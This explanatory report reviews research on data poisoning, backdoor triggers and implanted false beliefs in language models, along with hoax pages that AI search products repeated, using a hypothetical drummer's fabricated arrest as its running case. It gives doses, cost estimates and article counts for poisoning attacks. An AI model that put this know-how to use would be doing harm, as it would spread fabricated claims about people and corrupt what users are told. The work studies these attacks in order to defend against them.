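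The closest research on ordinary people, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), tested true information. In two studies with 303 residents of the European Union, GPT-4o generated personal details from people's names. It was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 kinds of detail, including hair color and languages spoken. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a name can suggest where someone grew up and which languages they speak. So the result doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned about these individuals from web pages.

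An experiment with a realistic accusation could harm the person it names. If the training text leaked, a crawler could collect it, and if the researchers released the model, anyone could ask it about the person. The claim would be difficult to remove from the model's weights afterward. Staufer and Morehouse found that 72% of participants wanted control over what models generate about their names, so many people would probably object to being named in such a test without their consent.

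Researchers could train a model on harmless invented claims about volunteers, such as a childhood hobby, and delete the model afterward. This would show how many pages it takes to teach a model something false about a person who hardly appears on the web. It would be weaker evidence about accusations of crime, because developers may train chatbots to decline questions about a private person's criminal record while letting them answer questions about hobbies.

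## How much false text it takes to change a model's answer

Published estimates of how much false text it takes to change a model's answers vary widely. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught models a new behavior with 250 documents, as little as 0.00016% of the training text. When Churina and colleagues made half of the training text false, no more than a third of their models' answers were false.

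Two other experiments used intermediate amounts of false text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used 0.1% of a corpus to teach models false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. All four teams added the text on purpose, which is called data poisoning.

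| Experiment | Added text | Dose | Opposing true text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | A trigger phrase followed by gibberish | 250 documents (0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens) | None | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | 0.001% of tokens | The rest of the corpus | More medical errors, unchanged benchmark scores |
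| Zhang and colleagues | Chats with false or biased comparisons | 0.1% of tokens | The rest of the corpus | A bias that survived chat training |
| Churina and colleagues | False answers to 52 questions | 10% to 100% of the new text | True answers to the same questions, plus earlier training | 5–9% false answers at the lowest dose, over 55% at the highest |

The percentages are not directly comparable because Churina and colleagues' new text covered only the facts they were testing, while the other three teams mixed their documents into general text.

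### The smallest doses

Each document that Souly and colleagues added consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, in that order. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. All of the models learned the behavior from 250 documents, but 100 documents were not enough. In a second test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The result again depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

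This result does not show that 250 web pages can overturn a known fact. Ordinary text doesn't teach a model what should follow the trigger phrase, so nothing contradicted the added documents. But a huge number of pages naming Paris as the capital of France would contradict a page naming Marseille. The behavior is also simpler than making a factual claim, since the model only has to recognize a phrase and write nonsense. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behavior would survive instruction tuning.

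Alber and colleagues put actual false claims into The Pile, a public training corpus, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as uncorrupted ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The technology site TechSpot reports that better prompts and instruction tuning did not fix it.

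The 0.001% is a share of all the text. Medicine is only part of The Pile, so false text made up a larger share of its medical text. The researchers estimate that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. A content farm could easily afford such an attack, but if the 40,000 articles were about thousands of different celebrities, there would be only a handful about each one.

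Alber and colleagues also propose a way to catch the errors after training. A program compares the claims in a model's answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall) with the share of flags that were correct (precision), was 85.7%. The precision follows from these two figures:

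precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The method suits medicine because experts have already recorded many of the relationships. It would be much less useful for the jazz drummer, because an arrest could have happened without being recorded in the database.

### Facts the model already knows

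Churina and colleagues tested whether false statements can displace facts a model has already learned. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on new text, a process called continual pretraining. The text covered 52 questions, such as which animal runs the fastest and what hockey players call the rubber object they hit. Each question had a true answer (cheetah, puck) and a plausible false one (tiger, ball). The answers appeared in passages written in various styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts.

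When a tenth of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. At nine tenths or more, the rate was over 55% for every model and peaked at about 64% for the largest. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half upward, but the detailed results don't support that.)

Another 25% to 35% of the answers were typically ambiguous. Among the clear answers, roughly 7% to 14% were false at the lowest dose, and 36% to 51% were false when half of the passages were false. So the models roughly reproduced the proportions in the new text, and their earlier training on cheetahs and pucks gave them little protection.

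However, the new text covered only these 52 facts. In a normal update, passages about the fastest animal would be a tiny part of the text, if they appeared at all. So the results don't mean that a model would give false answers a tenth of the time if a tenth of all web pages were false. Such narrow training can also damage a model more generally. Late in training, when the researchers asked models to justify their false answers, the explanations broke down into repetition and fragments.

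The models' preferences usually changed abruptly, after long periods with little movement. When models were trained only on false passages, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but they used four passages and up to 1,024 tokens per step, which would total up to a million. By then the model had been trained on about 4,000 passages, or 77 per fact. A developer who tested it slightly earlier might have concluded that the false text was harmless.

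The models ended up preferring the false version more strongly for common, concrete facts than for specialized or time-specific ones. This pattern may not hold more widely, because it comes from only 52 facts, but it is a reason to doubt that being well known is enough to protect a fact when a model reads many false versions of it.

A larger model needed much more text in a different experiment. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages in the main runs. The model typically began to answer in line with the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Churina and colleagues' models had been trained on at most about 20,000 tokens per fact when their answers first shifted.

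Several differences could explain the gap. Slocum and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and they gave each false claim a detailed background story, whereas Churina and colleagues only swapped one short answer for another. Plausibility also mattered. Plausible false claims, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, took fewer documents to implant than a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most celebrity hoaxes are plausible too, because they describe common events such as illnesses, lawsuits and funerals.

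### What survives chat training

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chatbots by training them on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four kinds of added text. Three used a trigger phrase to make the model write gibberish, reveal its instructions or comply with dangerous requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change which option the model preferred in a comparison. Every effect except compliance with dangerous requests persisted after chat training.

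The preference test is the most relevant to fabricated pages. It covered 50 pairs of rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the added text always favored the wrong answer. For each pair, the researchers used 40 questions for training and ten others for testing. They counted a success if the model assigned the promoted answer a higher probability than its opposite. After chat training, the altered models still gave the promoted answers more often than unaltered models did. One model's answer listed Texas as slightly smaller than California and gave areas for both states that were far too small.

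A dose of 0.1% here is 100 million tokens. If the 100 comparisons shared it equally, each got about a million tokens, or 2,000 articles of 500 tokens. That matches the lower end of Slocum and colleagues' range. Zhang and colleagues also found an effect that persisted at 0.001%, but they tested doses below 0.1% only for the gibberish trigger, so this result doesn't show whether such small doses can change a model's beliefs.

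The format of the added text probably helped its effect last through later chat training. Zhang and colleagues wrote the text as conversations between a user and a chatbot for this reason, although they did not use the exact format of that training. Fabricated news stories are rarely written as chats, so chat training may weaken their effect more.

### State media in ordinary web text

Chinese state media provides evidence from text that researchers did not plant. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for documents that closely matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Nature, 2026). They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. That share was about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it reached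 24%.

Commercial models had memorized some of this material. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text.

The researchers further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on state media to test the effect on its answers. After 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

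Not all of that shift is due to state media in particular. A companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, shows that further training on ordinary text from CulturaX also made the answers more favorable, but by less. CulturaX itself contains state media, which may partly explain this.

Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. When they were asked the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the answers to the Chinese questions more favorable 75.3% of the time. State media in the training data could cause this difference, but so could other differences between Chinese and English text.

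The study measured the tone of answers, and a favorable answer can be accurate, so the results do not show that state media taught the models false facts. State media is also far more consistent than a content farm. The finding that applies best to content farms is that a publisher can supply a tiny part of a corpus (1.64%) and still account for much of the text on one subject (24%).

### Whether count or share matters

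Alber and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2 assumes that the amount of false text has to grow in proportion to the corpus. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't, because 250 documents were enough for both their smallest and largest models. If only the share of false text mattered, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

There is also good evidence that a passage's share of the training text matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, including biographies of invented people, into training text up to 256 times each. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized them less well than one trained on 100 billion, even though both training sets contained the same number of copies. Timing also mattered, since a smaller model had forgotten the passages by the end of training when all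 the copies came in the first quarter.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which can offset the dilution. Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of text for two of their smaller models and got similar results, but the gibberish effect was so far above their threshold for success that it could have weakened somewhat and stayed above it.

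Neither the count nor the share of the whole corpus describes a contest between a false claim and a true one. A better measure is the false share of the text that addresses the same question. If a model simply reproduced the proportions in its training text, then

P(false answer) = F / (F + T)

where F and T are the numbers of false and true passages about the question. With a trigger phrase, T is zero and the result is 1, no matter how much unrelated text the corpus contains. When a tenth of Churina and colleagues' passages were false, the result is 0.1, which is close to what their models did.

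The formula ignores plausibility and forgetting, and it applies only once a model has been trained on enough copies of a claim to learn it. Most likely, the number of copies largely determines whether a model learns a claim, and a model of the same size needs more copies when the corpus is larger. The balance of true and false passages then largely determines which answer the model is more likely to give.

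For the drummer, T is close to zero, so the main obstacle to the false story is the count. Suppose that 250 documents were enough, as they were for the gibberish trigger, and that about 10% of a content farm's articles survived filtering, the illustrative rate from earlier. The publisher would need

250 / 0.098 ≈ 2,550

articles about the arrest. Someone posting comments on other people's pages would need about 190,000 attempts at the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. A publisher who lives on advertising has no reason to write 2,550 articles about a little-known drummer. For a celebrity, that number is more realistic, but there is also far more true text.

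### Stories that contradict each other

In most of these experiments, the false passages about a subject all agree. Commercial publishers are less consistent. For example, they invented four different accidents for Micky Dolenz. Suppose that half of the text on a question is true and the other half is divided equally among four incompatible stories. A model that reproduced those proportions would give the true answer a probability of 50% and each false one 12.5%, so the true answer would be four times as likely as any single false one.

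In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favor the truth more than its share of the training data would predict. He trained small models from scratch on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. When the errors were random, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solutions 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability, compared with the expected 50%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solutions got only about 50%.

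Models favored consistent errors when most of the examples contained them. Smaller models rated the false solution more probable in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the examples were false, and in 90% when 80% were. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not favor the originals. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they slightly favored the truth over one consistent false rule, so the result is not universal.

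This evidence suggests that contradictions weaken false stories mainly by splitting support between different versions, and only slightly because models favor the truth. But support is split only on the details that differ. All four stories about Dolenz include an accident, so they all support that detail.

Slocum and colleagues also found that their documents had a substantially larger effect when revised to agree better with one another and to state the false claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, so an unknown website's lack of reputation may do little to protect a model that trains on its stories.

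Some experiments use misinformation that people actually published. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false Facebook posts about arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires with models trained on corrected versions of the posts. The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They too agreed on the central claim, that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

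## What a model keeps after the false detail fades or is corrected

The bushfire posts drew on accurate police figures. On January 6, 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people since early November, some of whom received only a caution. They had charged 24 of these people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts claimed more than 180 arson arrests, which misstated both the number and what the police had done. Tian and Rizoiu tested which of these errors a model picks up and whether either one lasts.

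### The arson story without its number

The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 256,000 tokens of text. (Their main text names a newer Qwen model, but the appendix with the training details gives Qwen2.5-1.5B.) In the false condition, the text included 100 passages from the misleading posts. The corrected condition replaced these passages with accurate versions, and the neutral condition replaced them with ordinary background text. Each condition had three training runs. The text in every condition also correctly mentioned that 183 people had faced legal action, so a model could learn that number without the false posts.

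Each model then received 12 requests, such as one for a short news brief about the police update. Ten did not mention arson. Two people who did not know which model had written each answer marked the answers that claimed arrests for arson. They found the claim in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral training. The three runs with the false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers, so the exact rate is uncertain, but no other run produced more than one.

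Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. Models trained on the corrected posts also learned numbers poorly. They often stated correctly that police had charged people, but gave the wrong number, 14.

To separate the two errors, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording independently. They trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions:

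| Passages in the training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The word "arrests" was enough to teach the model the arrest claim, even next to the correct number. A publisher who corrects only the number in such a story would leave the more damaging claim in place.

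The models gave the false number less often as training continued, but they did not become more accurate. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. Early in training on the false posts, 22 of 48 answers were the false number, 183. By the end, only 3 were, and most of the 22 had changed to 133. The researchers used each answer to decide whether the number of charges was above 50 and whether it was above 100. Of these 96 decisions, 78 were wrong at the early point and 86 were wrong at the end.

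The false posts caused only part of this. Neutral models got 68 of the 96 decisions wrong, often because they also answered 133. With corrected posts, models got 48 wrong. No model in any condition ended up giving the correct number, 24.

### Why a false answer may not lead to a false decision

Tian and Rizoiu also used a game about capital cities to measure how a false fact affects decisions. They trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", usually 1,000 for each country they targeted. Matched controls received true statements in the same places. The researchers tested models directly by comparing the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin" as the end of a sentence about the French capital. After training on false statements, the models gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of these comparisons.

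In the game, a simple program has to pick the capital from eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. It asks the model seven questions, each about whether the capital is one of four listed cities. The program then picks the city that fits the most answers.

The lists are arranged so that any two cities differ on exactly four of the seven questions. If all seven answers are correct for Paris, Paris fits seven and Berlin fits three. If one of the four separating answers favors Berlin instead, Paris still wins six to four. Berlin wins only if at least three of those four answers favor it, or if two do and it wins the tie-break.

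These are the results for five of the models, with the matched control first in each pair:

| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Picked the false capital in the game | Picked the true capital in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
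| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's tolerance for a wrong answer is not the main reason. In the smallest model, false training raised the chance that a separating answer favored the false capital from about 28% to 42.4%. If the four answers were independent, and ignoring ties, the chance of picking the false capital would be

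4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

where p is the chance for one answer. This gives about 7% for p = 0.28 and 21% for p = 0.424, close to the rates in the table. So the gap is already there in the individual answers. A model that preferred Berlin in every direct comparison favored it in fewer than half of the separating questions.

One likely explanation is that the training text was repetitive. It used only five sentence patterns, and the direct test resembled them much more than the game did. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, taught small models invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled. After training on one repeated statement, models could often state a fact but not apply it. Accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer containing the fact than when they required a correct answer to the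 question. With 24 varied examples per fact, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Sixty differently worded articles about the drummer would therefore probably affect a model's decisions more than sixty copies of one sentence.

A correct direct answer can also hide a change. When Tian and Rizoiu used 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Before the false training, the model gave the true capital about 98 million times the probability of the false one, measured per token. Afterward the ratio was about 1.16, a drop that a test would miss if it recorded only which answer was more probable.

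Training on false statements also caused errors that looked unrelated to those statements. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, a third city can fit them best overall, so someone who saw only the final choice might not connect the mistake with the false statements.

The form of the request can also affect whether a model repeats a false detail. One model said that the currency used in Chile's capital was the Chilean peso, but when the researchers told it to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and the euro. Across 231 such questions, three models gave an answer about the false city 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they gave only the answer. Only four of these questions met the researchers' strictest conditions for a fair comparison, but a chatbot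 that writes out its reasoning could bring up a false claim in the same way.

### Correction by further training

If a false story disappears from the web, later training text will no longer contain it. Tian and Rizoiu simulated this by continuing to train affected models on text that did not mention the target countries. The false capitals persisted, appearing in 121 of 165 answers before the extra training and in 146 afterward. The invented facts in Chang and colleagues' experiment faded, but their model had been trained on each one at most ten times.

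Training on the true statements improved direct answers much more than performance in the game. In one study, researchers trained a model on data in which false statements about a set of capitals replaced all the true ones, and later trained it on the true ones. The model then preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from random choices. Models trained on the same true statements without earlier false training scored 88.4%.

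This does not show that the false capitals survived the correction, because the program picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. The models' answers to the game's questions had become nearly random, with "true" given about half the time whether or not it was correct. Before the correction, the models had scored 81% to 94% in the game. The correction therefore appears to have damaged a skill that the false training had left mostly intact, and it did so only in models that had received the false training.

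The result comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained three times. The researchers tried nine combinations of model and type of fact. In six, the models were too weak at the game to begin with. In two others, some models that had never been trained on false statements also did badly after the extra training, so the researchers could not attribute the damage to the false statements.

A second study added false statements and kept the true ones, which is closer to how the web works, because a fabricated story rarely replaces accurate pages. Correction brought direct preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The corrected models did better in some runs and worse in others than models that had never been trained on false statements.

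Some trace of the false statements remained even here. Models trained on the false statements and then corrected preferred the true capital only about a third as strongly, measured as a difference in log-probability, as models given the same correction without the false training. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the first group chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the second. But neither study matches the drummer's situation, in which the training text never contained a true statement about the supposed arrest.

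Developers can also change a fact by editing selected weights, without further training. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that this works for questions about a single fact but often fails when a question combines two. Their improved method raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, a 96% increase, which implies that accuracy had been only about 16%. An edited model might therefore correctly deny the drummer's arrest but still rely on the false claim when someone asks which local musicians would pass a background check.

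### Tests of belief depth

The capital experiments used short, repetitive and obviously false statements. Slocum and colleagues used conditions that made a false claim much more likely to spread through a model's answers. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents that agreed with one background story but took varied forms, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then measured belief depth, their term for how far an implanted claim behaves like a fact learned in ordinary training.

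The researchers first tested whether the model used the false claims in related tasks. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually worked from the false temperature, even when the request mentioned neither cakes nor temperatures. More varied documents made little difference to direct answers but led the model to use the false claims much more in these indirect tasks, which fits O'Neill and colleagues' findings.

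The researchers next tested whether the implanted claims held up when challenged. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. In another version, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Most claims survived both challenges, and the model sometimes cited details from the invented background story in reply. More reasoning didn't help much either. A separate 32-billion-parameter model switched from one version of a fact to the other while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

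The same claims were much less stable when the researchers put them in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in models trained to accept facts from their prompts. A user may therefore be able to argue a chatbot out of a false claim it found through a web search but not one it learned in training.

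In the last test, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. The probes labeled most implanted claims as true and the real facts those claims had replaced as false. A stricter version searched for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, and it detected most of the falsehoods. It missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five claims about slightly earlier events.

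More plausible false claims took hold better throughout. The probability the original model assigned to a claim predicted about 60% of the variation in how well it took hold. Claims that contradicted basic science took hold least. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text about it. A hoax about a musician's arrest is more like the plausible claims that passed the tests.

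However, the amount of false text was far larger than a content farm is likely to produce about one little-known person. Passing these tests also doesn't mean a claim works like ordinary knowledge in every respect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a model that passed similar tests but did not respond to later training as we would expect from its implanted belief.

### Checks that would miss a retracted story

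If the website that invented the drummer's arrest adds a retraction at the top of the article, the notice may do little to stop a model later trained on the page from learning the false claim. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. They also tried a longer warning that listed the false parts. Neither warning had much effect on how well the model learned plausible claims, although the model easily recognized the documents as untrustworthy when asked. A separate article stating that police never arrested the drummer would probably help more, since the corrected bushfire posts rarely led to arrest claims.

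The developer might then ask the model, "Did police ever arrest this drummer?" Even if the model clearly answers no, it could repeat the claim when the festival organizer requests a short biography for the program. The organizer could also mention the arrest in the request. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested 300 false statements and found that models often correct a statement presented alone but do not correct it when it appears in a routine writing task.

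Searching the model's answers for the story's details would miss answers that keep only the general claim. The invented article might have specified a $40,000 fraud, and the model might now write only that the drummer has had "legal problems". A search for the original number of arrests would also miss the bushfire answers that gave 13 or 133.

Standard benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the problem. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and it preferred the false location on all 12 of their own questions. Only six of the 14,042 questions in MMLU mention the spleen. Two of those are about its location, and the model answered both correctly. No standard benchmark is likely to have a question about the drummer.

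Adding a date to the question can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models that had learned both the former and the current holder of a position, such as a head of state. When a model preferred the former holder, adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" produced the current one in 61% to 81% of cases. A model trained on both the arrest story and its retraction might likewise pass a dated test and fail when a user leaves out the date. The comparison is imperfect because the former holder was once the right answer, whereas the arrest never happened.

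A test with web search switched on could completely hide the damage. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal categories in the prompt, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers by models trained on the false posts. The weights had not changed, so the claim could return when the models answer without that information.

A retraction in the prompt can also lead a model to drop a conclusion that other evidence still supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open models a simple selection task and then withdrew one piece of evidence. The models answered correctly 93.1% of the time when the answer had to change, but only 46.7% when other evidence still supported the original answer. After reading that the report of Nathan Merritt's death was false, for example, a chatbot might also reject his genuine cancer diagnosis.

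A better test would use many kinds of request, with search on and off, and have a person judge what each answer claims about the drummer. It would still need the comparison with another musician, because even the neutral bushfire models produced one false arrest claim in 36 answers.

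## How AI search repeats a false page within a day

Web search can stop a chatbot from repeating false claims it learned in training, but it can also introduce new ones. A fabricated page only has to appear in a search index and match someone's question. It doesn't need hundreds of copies, and it bypasses the filters that developers apply to training text.

### From question to answer

Suppose the festival organizer asks a chatbot whether the jazz drummer has ever been in trouble with the police. The chatbot's software rewrites the question as one or more search queries, perhaps the drummer's name followed by "arrest". It then chooses a few of the resulting pages, and the model summarizes passages from them, often with links.

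The rewriting step can help keep bad pages out. When Lily Ray, a search consultant who writes as lilyraynyc, asked the paid version of ChatGPT about a Google update in March 2026, it added the names of two respected specialists to its queries and limited some searches to particular sites. This works for a subject with known experts. But a query about the drummer will probably contain little more than a name and the word "arrest", and the fabricated page may match those words better than any other page.

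The chance of a false answer depends on two probabilities:

P(answer repeats story) = P(page retrieved) × P(story repeated, given retrieval)

A fabricated page competes only with other pages that match the question. If it reports an arrest that no other page mentions, a search about the arrest is almost certain to retrieve it. How likely the model is to then repeat the claim depends on how it treats claims with a single source and whether any other passage contradicts it.

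Readers can't always catch the error by following the links. Ray cites a New York Times analysis of Google's AI Overviews, in which 56% of the accurate answers linked to sources that did not fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier model. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. The second figure is lower partly because it counts individual claims, whereas a whole answer is not fully supported if even one of its claims lacks support.

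### The hot dog championship

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" on his personal website. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain as saying that he spent 20 minutes writing it and that every word was a lie. The article ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and listed below him some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission.

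Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking when Germain asked about hot-dog-eating tech journalists, but Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added "this is not satire" to it. For a while after that, they seemed to take it more seriously.

Despite the title of Schneier's post, the AI products almost certainly retrieved the false page through search, because a day is far too short for training. Ray writes that ChatGPT is believed to use Google's search results. If so, its answer and Google's may have the same cause, in which case the test involved fewer independent failures than the number of products listed.

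Germain chose a subject with no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. He also knew exactly what to ask, so the AI tools were nearly certain to retrieve his page. The test is therefore good evidence of what can happen after a page is retrieved, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into such pages.

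In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain told Pierre-Louis about a second invented article, on traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for the subject during the interview, the AI Overview described two officers who don't exist: a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic, and an officer in Miami who kept three hoops spinning.

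Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming to have beaten Germain at a later contest, but the chatbot Germain mentions still named him as the champion. Germain attributes this mainly to the number of pages that now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said that it was false. A report that exposes a hoax can make the hoax easier to find, though it also gives a model information it can use to reject it. On February 25, a reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted an answer from Grok that correctly described the championship as nonexistent and the article about it as deliberately fake.

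### An update that Google never made

Ray's own test used a subject that gets much more coverage. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article about a Google search update that never happened. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Many specialists write about Google's updates, but hers was the only site that claimed there had been one that month, so a data void can cover just a single claim.

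Google's AI Overview presented the update as real. When Ray asked about the pizza, it linked the invented detail to a real incident in 2024, when AI Overviews gave bad advice about pizza, which made the false answer more convincing. ChatGPT also repeated the claim but added that it did not match Google's official communications.

Ray wondered whether her site's strong reputation had helped. Germain succeeded with a site that had little traffic, which suggests that a strong reputation isn't necessary, at least when no other pages compete with the false one.

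The test followed a similar error that Ray had not planted. In 2025 she asked the search engine Perplexity for industry news, and it described a September "Perspectives" update that Google never made. Both its citations were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray thinks the false claim began in one AI-written article and other automated sites copied it. Months later, ChatGPT and two Google products still described the update's effects.

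These blogs resemble a content farm more than Germain's page does. The agencies wanted fresh articles at low cost, and nothing suggests they meant to mislead a chatbot. But the false claim was about a company's software, and marketing blogs usually earn money by attracting clients, not through advertisements.

### An invented paperweight company

A third test included a before-and-after comparison. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei and built its website in about an hour. He put 56 questions to eight AI products. Many of the questions assumed something false, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

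At first the company's website was the only source. The two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, sometimes confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Microsoft's Copilot invented reasons for the paperweights' popularity. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often declined to treat the company as real. So some products gave false answers before any false article existed, and without this first round, those errors would have seemed to come from the articles.

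Makosiewicz then added an official list of questions and answers to the company's website, with explicit denials of several rumors. He also published three false accounts that contradicted it and one another:

| Source | Supposed location | Other invented details |
|---|---|---|
| A blog | Nova City, California | 23 "master artisans", celebrity endorsements |
| A Reddit discussion | Seattle | Founder Robert Martinez, 11 artisans |
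| An "investigation" on Medium | Portland, Oregon | Founder Jennifer Lawson, about 9 employees |

Gemini and Perplexity now repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers (about 21 of 56 each). The two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7% (at most three answers each) and cited the official page in 84%. Gemini had earlier found no evidence that the company existed, but now gave its founder, city and annual production without expressing doubt.

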